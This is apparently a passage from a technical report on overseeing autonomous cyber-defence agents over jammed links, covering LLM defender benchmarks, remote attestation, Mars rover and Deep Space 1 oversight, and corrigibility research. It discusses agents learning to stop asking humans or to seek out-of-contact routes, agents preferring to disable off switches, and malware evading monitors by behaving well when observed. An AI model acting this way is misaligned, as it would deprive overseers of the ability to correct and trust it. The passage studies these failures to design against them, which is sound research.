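*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested poor communication more directly, by simulating four defenders guarding a region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Language models chose each side's moves. In one defending team, a commander assigned every task. In a second, each defender bid for tasks and an automatic auction settled conflicts. In the third, defenders chose for themselves without an auction. Across good and poor networks combined, intruders got through in 32% of episodes against the commander's team, 15% against the auction team and 29% against the independent defenders.

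When the researchers shortened the radio range, the share of episodes in which intruders got through rose by 18 percentage points for the commander's team, because only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The share rose by 12 points for the independent team and hardly changed for the auction team, even though the auction team's members formed one connected network only 14% of the time. The auction did work less well, with two or more defenders taking the same task in 27% of checks, compared with none on the ideal network. The estimates are rough because they come from 30 starting positions, and the increase for the commander's team could plausibly be anything from 1 to 36 points. The results still suggest that a team's performance drops less when its members can already make their own decisions before the network fails.

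### Language models as cyber defenders

A reinforcement learning agent trained on one network may do poorly on another, which is a practical drawback for military use. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* addresses this by giving the agent a fixed-size summary of the network, however many computers it has. Language models offer another solution, since their training already covers a good deal of computer security and they can work from a written description of the network.

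Early results were poor. Castro and colleagues tested language models in the fourth CAGE challenge and compared them with their own version of KEEP against several attackers. A team of KEEP agents averaged −493 and a team using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model averaged −2,547, though each test had only two episodes. Against one attacker, the language models scored worse than having no defenders. They sometimes misidentified which agent had sent a message. When the instructions did not define "remove", one model took it to mean disconnecting a computer, when it meant deleting malicious processes.

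More recent models did much better in a different simulator. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested defenders on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 computers. At each step, a defender could place a decoy, isolate a computer or do nothing. The reinforcement-learning defender was trained separately for each network, while the language models had no training for the task. On the largest network, the attacker achieved its final aim of disrupting a server in 15.2% of steps against the trained defender and in none against Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose language model.

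The improvement depended on letting the model choose the individual actions. When Llama only picked which part of the network to defend and left the actions to the trained defender, the attacker still succeeded in 9.25% of steps. These results come from one scripted attacker and a single random seed per setting, so the exact percentages could change in other conditions.

### Kott's judgement of 2018

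Kott wrote in 2018 that operating intelligently on a real battlefield was "beyond the current state of AI". An agent there would have to cope with a chaotic and deceptive environment, learn from a few unreliable observations, and run on a small computer with little electric power.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The tasks are mostly software work. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the newest models can work through a well-protected simulated company network without human help.

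AI can therefore now sometimes complete long, complicated work on a computer network. The need to learn from few examples is also less of an obstacle, since Doppalapudi and colleagues' models defended networks they had never trained on. Learning during the mission raises separate problems. A success rate of one half is useful for comparing models, but it is far too low for a vehicle's only defender, which would need to be reliable on whatever tasks it faced.

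Agents have also made some progress against deception. In one of Ullah and colleagues' tests, a compromised defender reported false positions for an intruder. Intruders got through in 22 of 60 episodes when the commander was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, and in 4 when it was the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol.

The limit on computing power is still a serious one, because the strongest models run in data centres.

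### What fits on board

Kott considered letting battlefield agents use powerful computers elsewhere but rejected the idea because the enemy would interfere with the connection. An agent that depends on a remote model loses access to it when it loses contact with its controller. It then has to rely on whatever its own computer can run, so it may become much less capable just when it has to work alone.

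Memory sets one limit. A language model's parameters have to fit in the computer's memory, and at 4 bits each, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte. Doppalapudi and colleagues stored their models in a compressed format of about this size. The table shows how often the attacker achieved its aim against each model, with approximate memory for the parameters alone:

| Defender | Memory | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
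|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, retrained each time | Not reported | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 GB | 4.45% | 5.75% | 14.10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 3.80% | 3.90% | 2.95% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (security model) | 4 GB | 0.15% | 3.20% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 0.60% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Trendyol-70B (security model) | 35 GB | 0.05% | 2.80% | 11.60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 GB | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

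A vehicle's internal network is closest to the smallest network tested. On that network, a security model that needs about 4 GB did nearly as well as the best general model and better than the trained defender, but the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the trained defender. Large models don't always do well, since one of the two largest did badly on the largest network.

These results are only indirect evidence about vehicles. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran every model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, so the results show how well smaller models choose, but not how quickly they would run on a vehicle's own hardware or how much battery they would use.

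Speed is another limit. In Ullah and colleagues' simulation, the low-cost model typically took 2.0 seconds to answer over the internet, and the more capable one took 5.7 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation during each call, so the delay did not affect their results. In the earlier example of malware that disables a steering computer in 5 seconds, the more capable model would answer too late even with a working link.

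Reinforcement-learning agents are much faster than language models. In Castro and colleagues' tests, they finished a run in 45 seconds, while the fastest language model took 78 minutes. They also need little hardware. Under the CAGE rules, each entry had three hours to finish 50,000 steps on a small cloud server, or about 0.2 seconds per step for all five defenders and the simulator together.

A designer could use a fast trained agent for immediate responses and a mid-sized language model for less urgent planning. If a stronger remote model helps while the link is up, the designer should also test the agent without it, because good results with the remote model are weak evidence of how the agent will perform during jamming.

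### Competence and judgement

An agent can be good at removing malware but bad at deciding when to remove it. That decision takes judgement, which includes leaving a harmless program alone, recognising when the evidence is too weak, and waiting for a person when a delay would do little harm. Most published scores measure competence at the task rather than judgement.

Doppalapudi and colleagues' simulator deducts 10 points when a defender isolates a healthy computer, but the rates they published do not count these mistakes. The rates count the attacker's successes and failures, so a defender that isolated every computer at the start could look excellent, even though doing this on the supply vehicle would have cut off the steering.

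The CAGE scores include some of the harm that defenders cause, and unnecessary repairs are common. Only 45.6% of KEEP's recovery actions were correct by its own criterion. False alarms cause some of the unnecessary repairs. Ordinary user activity has a 1% chance of raising an alert, so 50 users who each acted at every step would produce about 250 false alerts in an episode. The simulator deducts one point for each restore. Rice and colleagues found that these deductions accounted for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL, so H-MARL scored better mostly because it ordered fewer restores.

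An agent can also be too cautious. Castro and colleagues' language model avoided restoring computers, possibly because of the emphasis in its instructions on how this would disrupt users. A few words may have determined how cautious the agent was, without anyone intending to set a policy.

How much authority an agent can use well depends on its ability. Ullah and colleagues gave the low-cost model in their auction team more authority. It could set the bidding formula's weights directly, rather than choose among prepared options, and could drop an intruder from pursuit. Intruders then got through in 53% of episodes, up from 15%. The model had reduced the weight on searching, so its team overlooked more of them. In a harder test with four intruders and a perfect network, both the low-cost model and GPT-6.1 Sol had high authority. Intruders got through in 23 of 30 episodes with the low-cost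 model and in 7 of 30 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The AICA procedure for unanswered questions gives an agent more to decide when it loses its link. But if the agent switches to a weaker model at that point, Ullah and colleagues' result suggests that it should have fewer choices, drawn from options that people prepared beforehand. A stronger on-board model could have more choices.

A direct test of judgement would need cases in which the right response is to wait or do nothing, and it would have to count the harm from acting anyway. It would also need a person the agent could ask over a link that sometimes failed. The fourth CAGE challenge includes false alarms and penalises lost work, but its defenders have no person to ask.

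## What can people see and correct once contact returns?

An agent that cannot reach anyone can still record what it observes and does, so that people can judge its decisions later. Oversight then happens at intervals. The agent sends its record when the link allows, and people review it and change the agent's orders or software. Those changes apply until the next review.

Suppose the supply vehicle loses contact from noon to 14:00, and at 12:20 its defensive software quarantines a navigation program. At 14:00 the analyst can release the program, forbid the agent to quarantine it again, or correct the detection rule that raised the alarm. None of these actions can undo the 100 minutes the vehicle drove without navigation. A review corrects only later decisions, but it limits how long a mistake lasts. With contact every two hours, a bad rule can do harm for two hours plus the time people need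 to notice it.

### What the agent must record and report

Kott and colleagues include parts of this cycle in the AICA design, including software updates, reports on each order, and a requirement that the agent supply, on request, data for judging whether it is trustworthy. A jammed agent can't meet that requirement immediately, so in practice it has to keep the data ready and send them when it can.

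A list of actions is not enough for that judgement, because malware that had taken over the agent could send a plausible list. The controller also needs evidence about the agent itself, such as whether its program is still the one people installed.

To record actions, Kott and colleagues sketch a format called an *episode*, which they intended for learning but which would also suit a reviewer. An episode lists in order what the agent did and what it then observed, and ends with a score for the resulting situation. In one example, the agent checks its files, finds one it did not expect, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. It then observes traffic from the enemy's command server. A log entry reading "file deleted, success" would be accurate, but the episode shows that the deletion did not end the infection. The episode doesn't show which other responses the agent considered, and a reviewer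 would need to know that to judge the choice.

### Short reports and old information

De Lucia and colleagues expect agents to store compressed records and upload them to a central repository once power and bandwidth improve. Soldiers would see only a small subset of the alerts, since irrelevant or wrong information could harm the mission.

Some selection of what to send is unavoidable. If an agent logs 50 events a second at 200 bytes each, a two-hour outage produces 72 megabytes. The jam-resistant link in the earlier example carried 1,000 bits a second, so sending the full log would take almost a week. Sending a log compressed to a tenth of its size would still take 16 hours, while a 2,000-byte summary would take 16 seconds.

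The agent has to write that summary, and it can only report what it noticed. If it mistook an infection for a routine update, the infection will be missing from the list of important events. One remedy is to add a random sample of the events the agent considered unimportant. If it misjudged 10 of 1,000 such events, a sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one. The analyst still has to recognise that event as important, and can then request the full log for the minutes around it.

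Reports also go out of date. A summary of the vehicle's state at 14:00 may reach the analyst at 14:05, and the reply may arrive at 14:20. By then the quarantined program may have escaped, or the vehicle may have entered combat. Like any other order that may arrive late, the reply needs to state when it expires and under what conditions it applies.

### Checking that nobody has taken over the agent

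The main technical method for checking an agent from a distance is *remote attestation*, which relies on a protected chip in the agent's computer. As the computer starts, the chip stores a hash of each piece of software. The controller later sends a random number, and the chip signs and returns that number with the stored hashes. If the hashes match those of the approved software, the computer started with that software. The random number prevents malware from replaying an old answer.

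Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini, who wrote the part on trust in Kott and colleagues' report, warn that such a chip measures software only at start-up. If the vehicle starts at 08:00 and malware alters the agent's program in memory at 12:05, a check at 14:00 will still return the correct hashes from 08:00. Restarting the computer would remove malware that exists only in memory, but also interrupt the computer's work and erase evidence. Dushku and Mancini therefore call for new ways to check each part of the agent while it runs.

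They also suggest judging an agent by its behaviour. Other agents could give it a reputation score, and the control node could compare its reports with information from elsewhere. If the agent reports that the vehicle's radio was idle at a time when a nearby receiver picked up its signal, something is wrong. But malware that behaves well whenever others can observe it would keep a good score, and a long outage gives it plenty of time unobserved.

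### Damage and lost evidence

Even good backups cannot undo some damage. Nobody can retrieve a file that malware has already sent to the enemy, though people can change the passwords or plans in the file.

The record may also disappear with the vehicle, or an enemy may capture the record. De Lucia and colleagues suggest splitting stored information into fragments and spreading them over many devices, so that an enemy who captures a few devices cannot reconstruct the information. This requires working links between the devices, so an isolated vehicle would have to keep everything on board until contact returned. If the vehicle were lost before then, the record of its last hours could be lost too.

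### Hiding from malware while reporting to people

The agent's duty to report conflicts with its need to stay hidden from malware, since every report creates network traffic that malware might detect. Keeping a detailed record could also expose the agent because it uses memory and processing power, which Kott and colleagues list among the risks to the agent's stealth.

Blue-17, the agent in the 28-second scenario, dealt with this by disguising its messages as ordinary traffic. The disguise makes the messages harder for malware to find, but it also makes the agent look more like malware. Other friendly security software might detect a hidden program sending encrypted fragments by several routes and try to remove it. The people who run that software need a secret way to recognise the agent, but an enemy who learned the secret could use it to pose as the agent.

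Authentication resolves part of the conflict. The agent can stay silent towards everyone except a controller who proves their identity, and the controller can check which agent's key signed the reply. Authentication does not hide the fact that they exchanged a message, and it offers no protection if malware can use the agent's key. If agents must answer on request, an enemy who steals a controller's key could also use it to make hidden agents reveal themselves.

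A *separate reporting path* can help with some of this. De Lucia and colleagues want the agent to run outside the operating system it protects, on the same device, so that malware in the operating system cannot see it or feed it false information. A sensor elsewhere on the network would be further from the malware but could not examine the device's files. Designers could use both and compare their reports. They could also add a recorder on separate hardware that allows new entries but not deletions. Malware that took over the agent at 12:05 could then falsify later entries but not remove earlier ones.

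Separating reporting paths or sensors helps only to the extent that they are independent. Two paths that share a radio both fail when the enemy jams it, and two sensors on the same circuit board can fail together. A second path also doesn't help if the vehicle has to keep radio silence. The simplest compromise between staying hidden and reporting is to do them at different times. The agent stays hidden and records during the mission, then reports in full over a cable at base, so its controller sees more, but later.

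### Driving on Mars one plan at a time

Spacecraft operators have worked with intermittent contact for decades, though their delays are predictable and they face no adversary. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) cannot steer its Perseverance rover in real time. Its planners study images and data from the rover and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They send the plan through NASA's network of large antennas, and the rover carries it out. From the rover's reports, they then learn how the drive went and where the next plan has to start.

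During the drive, the rover steers itself. Its software looks up to 15 metres ahead, checks the ground under each wheel and chooses a path around obstacles, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). People mark areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of, which is a form of advance authority.

NASA (2026) reported that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. It had covered 45.22 km in 2,006 Martian days. According to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026), the rover drove itself for more than 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

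*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives the 90% figure, but its breakdown by driving mode, which runs to December 2025, shows that the rover covered 75% of the distance in the mode in which it avoids obstacles by itself. For another 23%, it followed the path from Earth directly. The 75% figure is the better guide to how often the rover was free to choose its own way.

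When the rover meets a problem it cannot handle, it ends the drive and waits for people. For more serious faults, spacecraft have a *safe mode*, in which they suspend their planned work, keep themselves powered and able to communicate, and wait for instructions. This usually prevents further harm, but it can cause long delays.

Maimone and colleagues describe a case in which stopping let people correct the rover's orders. The rover measures its progress by comparing successive camera images, and in late 2024 it reached ground so featureless that the comparison kept failing. Two drives ended early because the rover could not tell whether its wheels were slipping, so its standard protection stopped it. The planners knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even after 20 metres of turning its wheels without moving forward. For the third drive, they switched off the standard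 protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres, then recovered as the rover reached more varied ground.

A correction can also cause a new fault. The team had changed some motor settings to prevent abrupt braking, and current readings from the steering motors were later unusually high on easy ground. Engineers found that the new settings had made the software stop monitoring the motors too soon. They lengthened the monitoring time to 120 seconds. The rover's reports let them find the mistake, and the rover was in no danger while they looked for it.

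Engineers now use AI to plan rover drives too. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had chosen. The planning took place on Earth, and JPL's engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. People could therefore review the AI's plan before the rover carried it out, which they can't do with decisions an agent makes during an outage.

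### The Remote Agent Experiment

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI system temporary control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technologies. Operators normally sent a spacecraft detailed, timed commands, but they gave this system, Remote Agent, goals such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for a given share of the week. One part of the software planned how to reach the goals, a second carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults. Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude (the direction the craft points) and a set of power switches, according to *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report* by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues.

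The team could take back control by shutting Remote Agent down with a single command, which the probe's ordinary fault protection could also send. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control helped persuade the mission's managers to allow the test. An unrelated fault had put the probe into safe mode on 6 May. Recovery took about a week, and the team had to skip a 12-hour trial meant to build confidence.

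The main test began on the morning of Monday 17 May. Remote Agent's planner soon worked through its options in a different order from the one the team had seen on the ground. The team could tell by comparing it with an identical planner running on Earth. The comparison did not show why the order differed, so people had to find the cause, which was a harmless difference in the probe's file of target asteroids.

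The team also simulated a camera switch stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power. It photographed its targets while the probe could not communicate with Earth, then started the engine.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as planned. The probe was safe, so they did not shut the software down at once. The mission's chief engineer explained in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) that they avoided any action that might spoil the diagnosis and sent commands to learn more about the software's state. Some of the answers gave them clues, and they ended the test late that afternoon. A back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine turned the engine off.

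By then the team had found the cause. Two parts of the software that carried out the plan were running at the same time, each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The programmers had left out a safeguard that would have kept the two parts from interfering with each other. The fault depended on exact timing and had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). If it had affected 1 run in 1,000, it would have had a 95% chance of appearing in those tests. It appeared on the first day in space, which suggests that the timing on the probe differed from the timing in the tests.

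The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. A review board had made similar decisions in the months before the flight, rejecting 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including 6 of the last 10, because each change could introduce new faults and there was little time to test for them.

The managers changed the orders instead. The team designed a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives and tried it overnight on a ground simulator. They judged the fault unlikely to recur, but their evidence was weak because it came from the same ground runs that had failed to predict the fault. They also prepared a procedure for completing most of the objectives if it did recur.

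Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May and met all the remaining objectives. During the run, a message about the engine's state was lost between the probe's ordinary software and Remote Agent. This left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine, but did no harm. Bernard and colleagues noted that repeating such messages regularly would have avoided the error.

Lost messages had also misled the people on the ground. Remote Agent mostly reported changes, so people might need an earlier message to understand a later one. One display couldn't handle gaps and showed the plan's progress incorrectly. Another used the messages' serial numbers to show where some were missing. An agent on a jammed link should number its messages too, and send a complete summary from time to time, so that one lost message doesn't distort everything after it.

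### What changes when there is an enemy

The Deep Space 1 team had about nine hours between noticing the fault and ending the test. A message to the probe and back took 13.5 minutes, so they had time for about 40 successive questions and answers. They could safely take that long because an engine running too long did little harm. On the supply vehicle, malware might do its damage before the first answer arrived.

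The back-up command is easier to copy. When the agent isolates the steering computer, it could also schedule the end of the isolation, so the computer comes back even if the agent freezes. But malware might wait for the isolation to end. The agent should schedule an automatic end only where losing the computer is more dangerous than releasing the malware.

Running a copy of the agent on the ground can also help. If the copy receives the same data but makes a different decision, the analyst has reason to investigate. But if malware has fed the agent false data, the copy will receive the same false data and make the same wrong decision, so the analyst needs data from a source that the malware does not control. The Deep Space 1 team could trust reports that the software was otherwise healthy because nothing on board was designed to deceive them.

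The single shutdown command is also riskier in war, because an enemy who forged it could disable the vehicle's defences with one message. The command therefore needs strong authentication, and so do software updates, since a forged update would give an enemy even more control.

Contact may also be too short for an update. Remote Agent's program was 4.7 megabytes after compression, and at the probe's receiving rate of about 1,000 bits a second, sending all of it would have taken more than ten hours, which the team could plan for. An analyst who regains contact with the vehicle for five minutes at the same rate can send about 37 kilobytes, easily enough to withdraw a permission or add a rule. A new program would have to wait until the vehicle was back at camp, where people could also test it first.

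## Can a learning agent come to ignore people it rarely hears from?

People can change an agent's program when it is back at camp, but an agent that learns also changes its own behaviour during a mission. De Lucia and colleagues wrote that it would be undesirable for Blue-17, the agent in their 28-second scenario, to learn that requests to its control node are "generally fruitless" and stop making them.

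In the same paper, De Lucia and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for a successful course of action, which could teach it to ignore people it rarely hears from. Their example is Blue-17's defeat of Red-35. Blue-17 had first asked the control node a question and received no answer. An agent that learned from that reward could conclude that asking had wasted ten seconds and that acting alone had worked.

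### How an agent stops asking

A small model shows how this could happen. It is only an illustration and not part of the AICA design. Let:

- c be the cost of asking, in battery power, delay and the risk that the enemy detects the transmission
- r be the probability that an answer arrives
- V be the amount by which an answer improves the result

An agent that seeks the highest reward asks only when:

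rV > c

If V is 10 and c is 1, the agent asks as long as its estimate of r is above 0.1. On a link where 70% of requests get an answer, each request gains 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average. If the enemy jams the link all day, asking gains nothing and the agent is right to stop.

The agent's mistake is not asking again after the jamming ends. It learns about r only by asking, so once it stops, nothing raises its estimate. The link may work perfectly for the rest of the mission, but the agent never finds out and keeps making decisions that a person could have improved.

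How soon this happens depends on how much weight the agent gives to recent experience. Suppose it starts with an estimated 0.7 chance of getting an answer, and each result moves that estimate a fifth of the way toward 1 (an answer) or 0 (silence). Nine unanswered requests in a row lower the estimate to 0.094. At one request every five minutes, that takes about 45 minutes of jamming. An agent that averaged over its whole history, and had received 70 answers to its first 100 requests, would need more than 600 unanswered requests in a row before its estimate fell below 0.1. But it would also be slow to notice that a link really had failed.

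An enemy who knew how the agent learned could jam it for 45 minutes and then switch off the jammer before anyone located it. The agent would stay silent even after the jamming stopped.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a related problem, in which human interruptions distort what an agent learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the person has unintentionally taught the robot to stay indoors and neglect the more important job.

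Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the value of the one the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but half the time a person forces a stop worth 0. Q-learning still uses 10, while Sarsa averages 5, which makes a Sarsa agent less inclined to get into that position again.

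Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning the agent eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa is not, but a small change to its update rule makes it so. After an interruption, the changed rule uses an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the person forced.

This matters on an intermittent link because a remote controller can interrupt the agent only while the link is up. An agent trained with unmodified Sarsa might learn that it gets more reward when it is out of contact. If it also chose the vehicle's route, it could come to favour routes through valleys with poor reception.

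The proofs for both rules assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in each situation infinitely often. A vehicle that can be destroyed does not meet these conditions. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, as not safely interruptible without modification. Its simple test for safe interruptibility can also fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, and an agent that detects jamming may know that no interruption can reach it.

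Safe interruptibility does not prevent an agent from learning to stop asking, because it covers interruptions that people impose on the agent, and asking is the agent's own choice. A Q-learning agent will correctly learn that a request on a dead link reduces its reward by 1 and brings no benefit. In theory, an agent that keeps trying every action will discover that the link has recovered, but this may take a long time. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the rate of random trials is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a situation, so after 10,000 visits it is a hundredth of its initial value.

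### Why an agent would want an answer

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives an agent a reason to accept human control. The agent can take a proposed action, shut itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. The agent and the person share a payoff, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

Suppose deleting a program is worth 25 with probability 0.6 and −25 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 5 on average. Waiting is worth 15, because the person allows the good deletions and stops the bad ones. The difference, 10, is V in the earlier model.

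As the agent becomes more certain, V shrinks. If the deletion is good with probability 0.98, acting alone is worth 24 and waiting is worth 24.5, so V is only 0.5. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the agent would not ask even on a perfect link. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but an agent can be confidently wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which errors in an agent's model of the reward remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

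The original game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that if there is a penalty, the best agent will sometimes take an action it is unsure about without asking. The paper finds another problem when the game lasts many rounds and the person can only approve an action or order a shutdown. Suppose one action loses 1 point, another gains 1, and the agent has 100 rounds. If it proposes the first action and the person orders a shutdown, the agent can earn more by staying on and proposing the second. A third reply, "wait", solves this by letting the person reject an action without switching the agent off, and it would make the reply only one bit longer.

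An agent may also be able to get the information from another source. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that such an agent might prefer to disable its off switch, learn from that source and only then decide.

### When each side knows something different

On the supply vehicle, the agent can examine files that the analyst cannot see, while the analyst knows more about the mission. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this situation. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The agent knows only whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

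| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, partly because the person can infer from a request that the code is modern. So the best agent sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and answering carries no penalty.

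A better link can make an agent defer less. An agent that could send the person everything it had observed could leave every decision to them. But Garber and colleagues constructed games with limited messages in which allowing one more possible message changes the agent from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. The extra message never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce human control. They studied only single decisions and asked whether such games are common in practice.

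A controller can also be unresponsive while the radio works. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. Its planned grasp would lose 840 points on average, and asking the operator carries a 100-point penalty. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grasp gains 430 points, so the operator expects a net gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. The robot anticipates this, does not ask, and topples the stack.

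If the operator understood that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, the operator would treat the request as a warning and stop the grasp. Asking would then be worthwhile if the chance that the operator had the preferences in the example was above 100/840, or about 0.12. This is the rV > c calculation with doubt about the operator in place of doubt about the radio. The robot can also fall into the same trap, because it sees how the operator responds only when it asks.

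Agents can learn to ask for supervision at sensible times if someone is there to answer. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent together with a simulated human supervisor, which could overrule the agent only if the agent asked. Their shared reward penalised safety violations, requests and supervision. In a grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the supervisor learned to step in there. They completed the task with no violations, although the supervisor had no information about the goal and chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. In a more realistic test, two 30-billion-parameter language models acted as the agent and the supervisor. They learned to concentrate requests and supervision on risky steps, such as giving someone access to a smart lock. The supervisor was always available in both tests, so neither shows what the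 agents would have learned during long outages.

### When feedback goes missing

An agent that is out of contact may also receive no verdict on what it did. Researchers describe such problems as *monitored Markov decision processes*, in which every action has a reward but the agent cannot always see it. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin or a large one, but sees their value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that assumes the best about anything it has not seen treats the coins as equally good and takes the small one, which is closer. To learn that the large coin is better, it has to press the button and accept the penalty. Asking a controller for a verdict is similar, except that on a jammed link the agent may accept the penalty and still see nothing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025)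 notes that earlier models, in which accepting the penalty always revealed the reward, could not describe feedback that depends on chance.

If feedback never arrives, the problem can be what *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls "hopeless". If some arrives, the agent can learn a model of the reward and use it to estimate the rewards it doesn't observe. A cyber-defence agent could use such a model to estimate whether an analyst would have approved a deletion, though estimates based on quiet days in camp may be wrong in combat.

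The agent should therefore record silence as missing feedback, not as a score of zero. Suppose the analyst responds to 1 in 10 of its deletions and approves 90% of those. The average approval score is 0.9 if the agent leaves out the unanswered deletions, but 0.09 if it counts them as zeros. With the lower score, the agent would learn to avoid deletions that the analyst usually approves.

The same care applies to asking. Silence is evidence that r is low, but it isn't evidence about V. An agent that learns only one overall value for asking mixes the two. If it tracks r and V separately, it can start asking again as soon as it has reason to think the link is back.

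An agent that learns from the answers to its requests should need to make fewer of them, so a fall in requests is not always a bad sign. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) makes asking less often an explicit aim. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks add up quickly, and an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. Over time it should become nearly as safe as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. But this mentor answers whenever the agent asks, whereas an agent on a jammed link could ask just as rarely without having learned anything.

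### A fixed duty to ask

One remedy is to fix the rules for when the agent must ask humans, so that learning cannot change them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that mechanisms for shutting down or overriding an agent operate outside its reasoning, where it cannot tamper with them. A designer could handle requests in a similar way, using a small separate program that contacts the control node whenever a case is of a type on a list. Carey made a related argument for systems that will obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works.

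Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead builds the priority into the agent's goals. The agent has five separate goals, with deference to people ranked first and the task last, weighted so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference. If asking people counted as deference, the agent would not weigh it against battery power or time.

The drawback is a steady stream of useless requests. At one every five minutes, an eight-hour outage would bring a penalty of 96 units in the earlier model. Each request could also reveal the vehicle's position, so people would have to suspend the duty during radio silence.

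Requiring at least one request an hour would cut the loss to 8 units. If the link then recovered and 70% of requests got an answer, the first answer would come after just under an hour on average. Each answer moves the agent's estimate of r a fifth of the way toward 1, so one answer would raise the estimate to at least 0.2, however low it had fallen, and that is high enough for the agent to resume asking normally.

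The control node could shorten this delay by broadcasting a brief authenticated signal at intervals. The agent could listen without transmitting and ask again once it heard the signal. However, the broadcasts would help the enemy locate the control node. Also, if the jammer were near the control node, the agent might hear the signal even though its own requests could not get through.

Learning can still weaken the duty indirectly. If the agent must ask only about serious cases and also learns which cases are serious, it may start to classify more of them as routine. It could also send each request and act before anyone has time to reply. Designers would also have to fix the list of serious cases and a minimum wait, at least where waiting is safe.

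### Rewarding requests and varying the link

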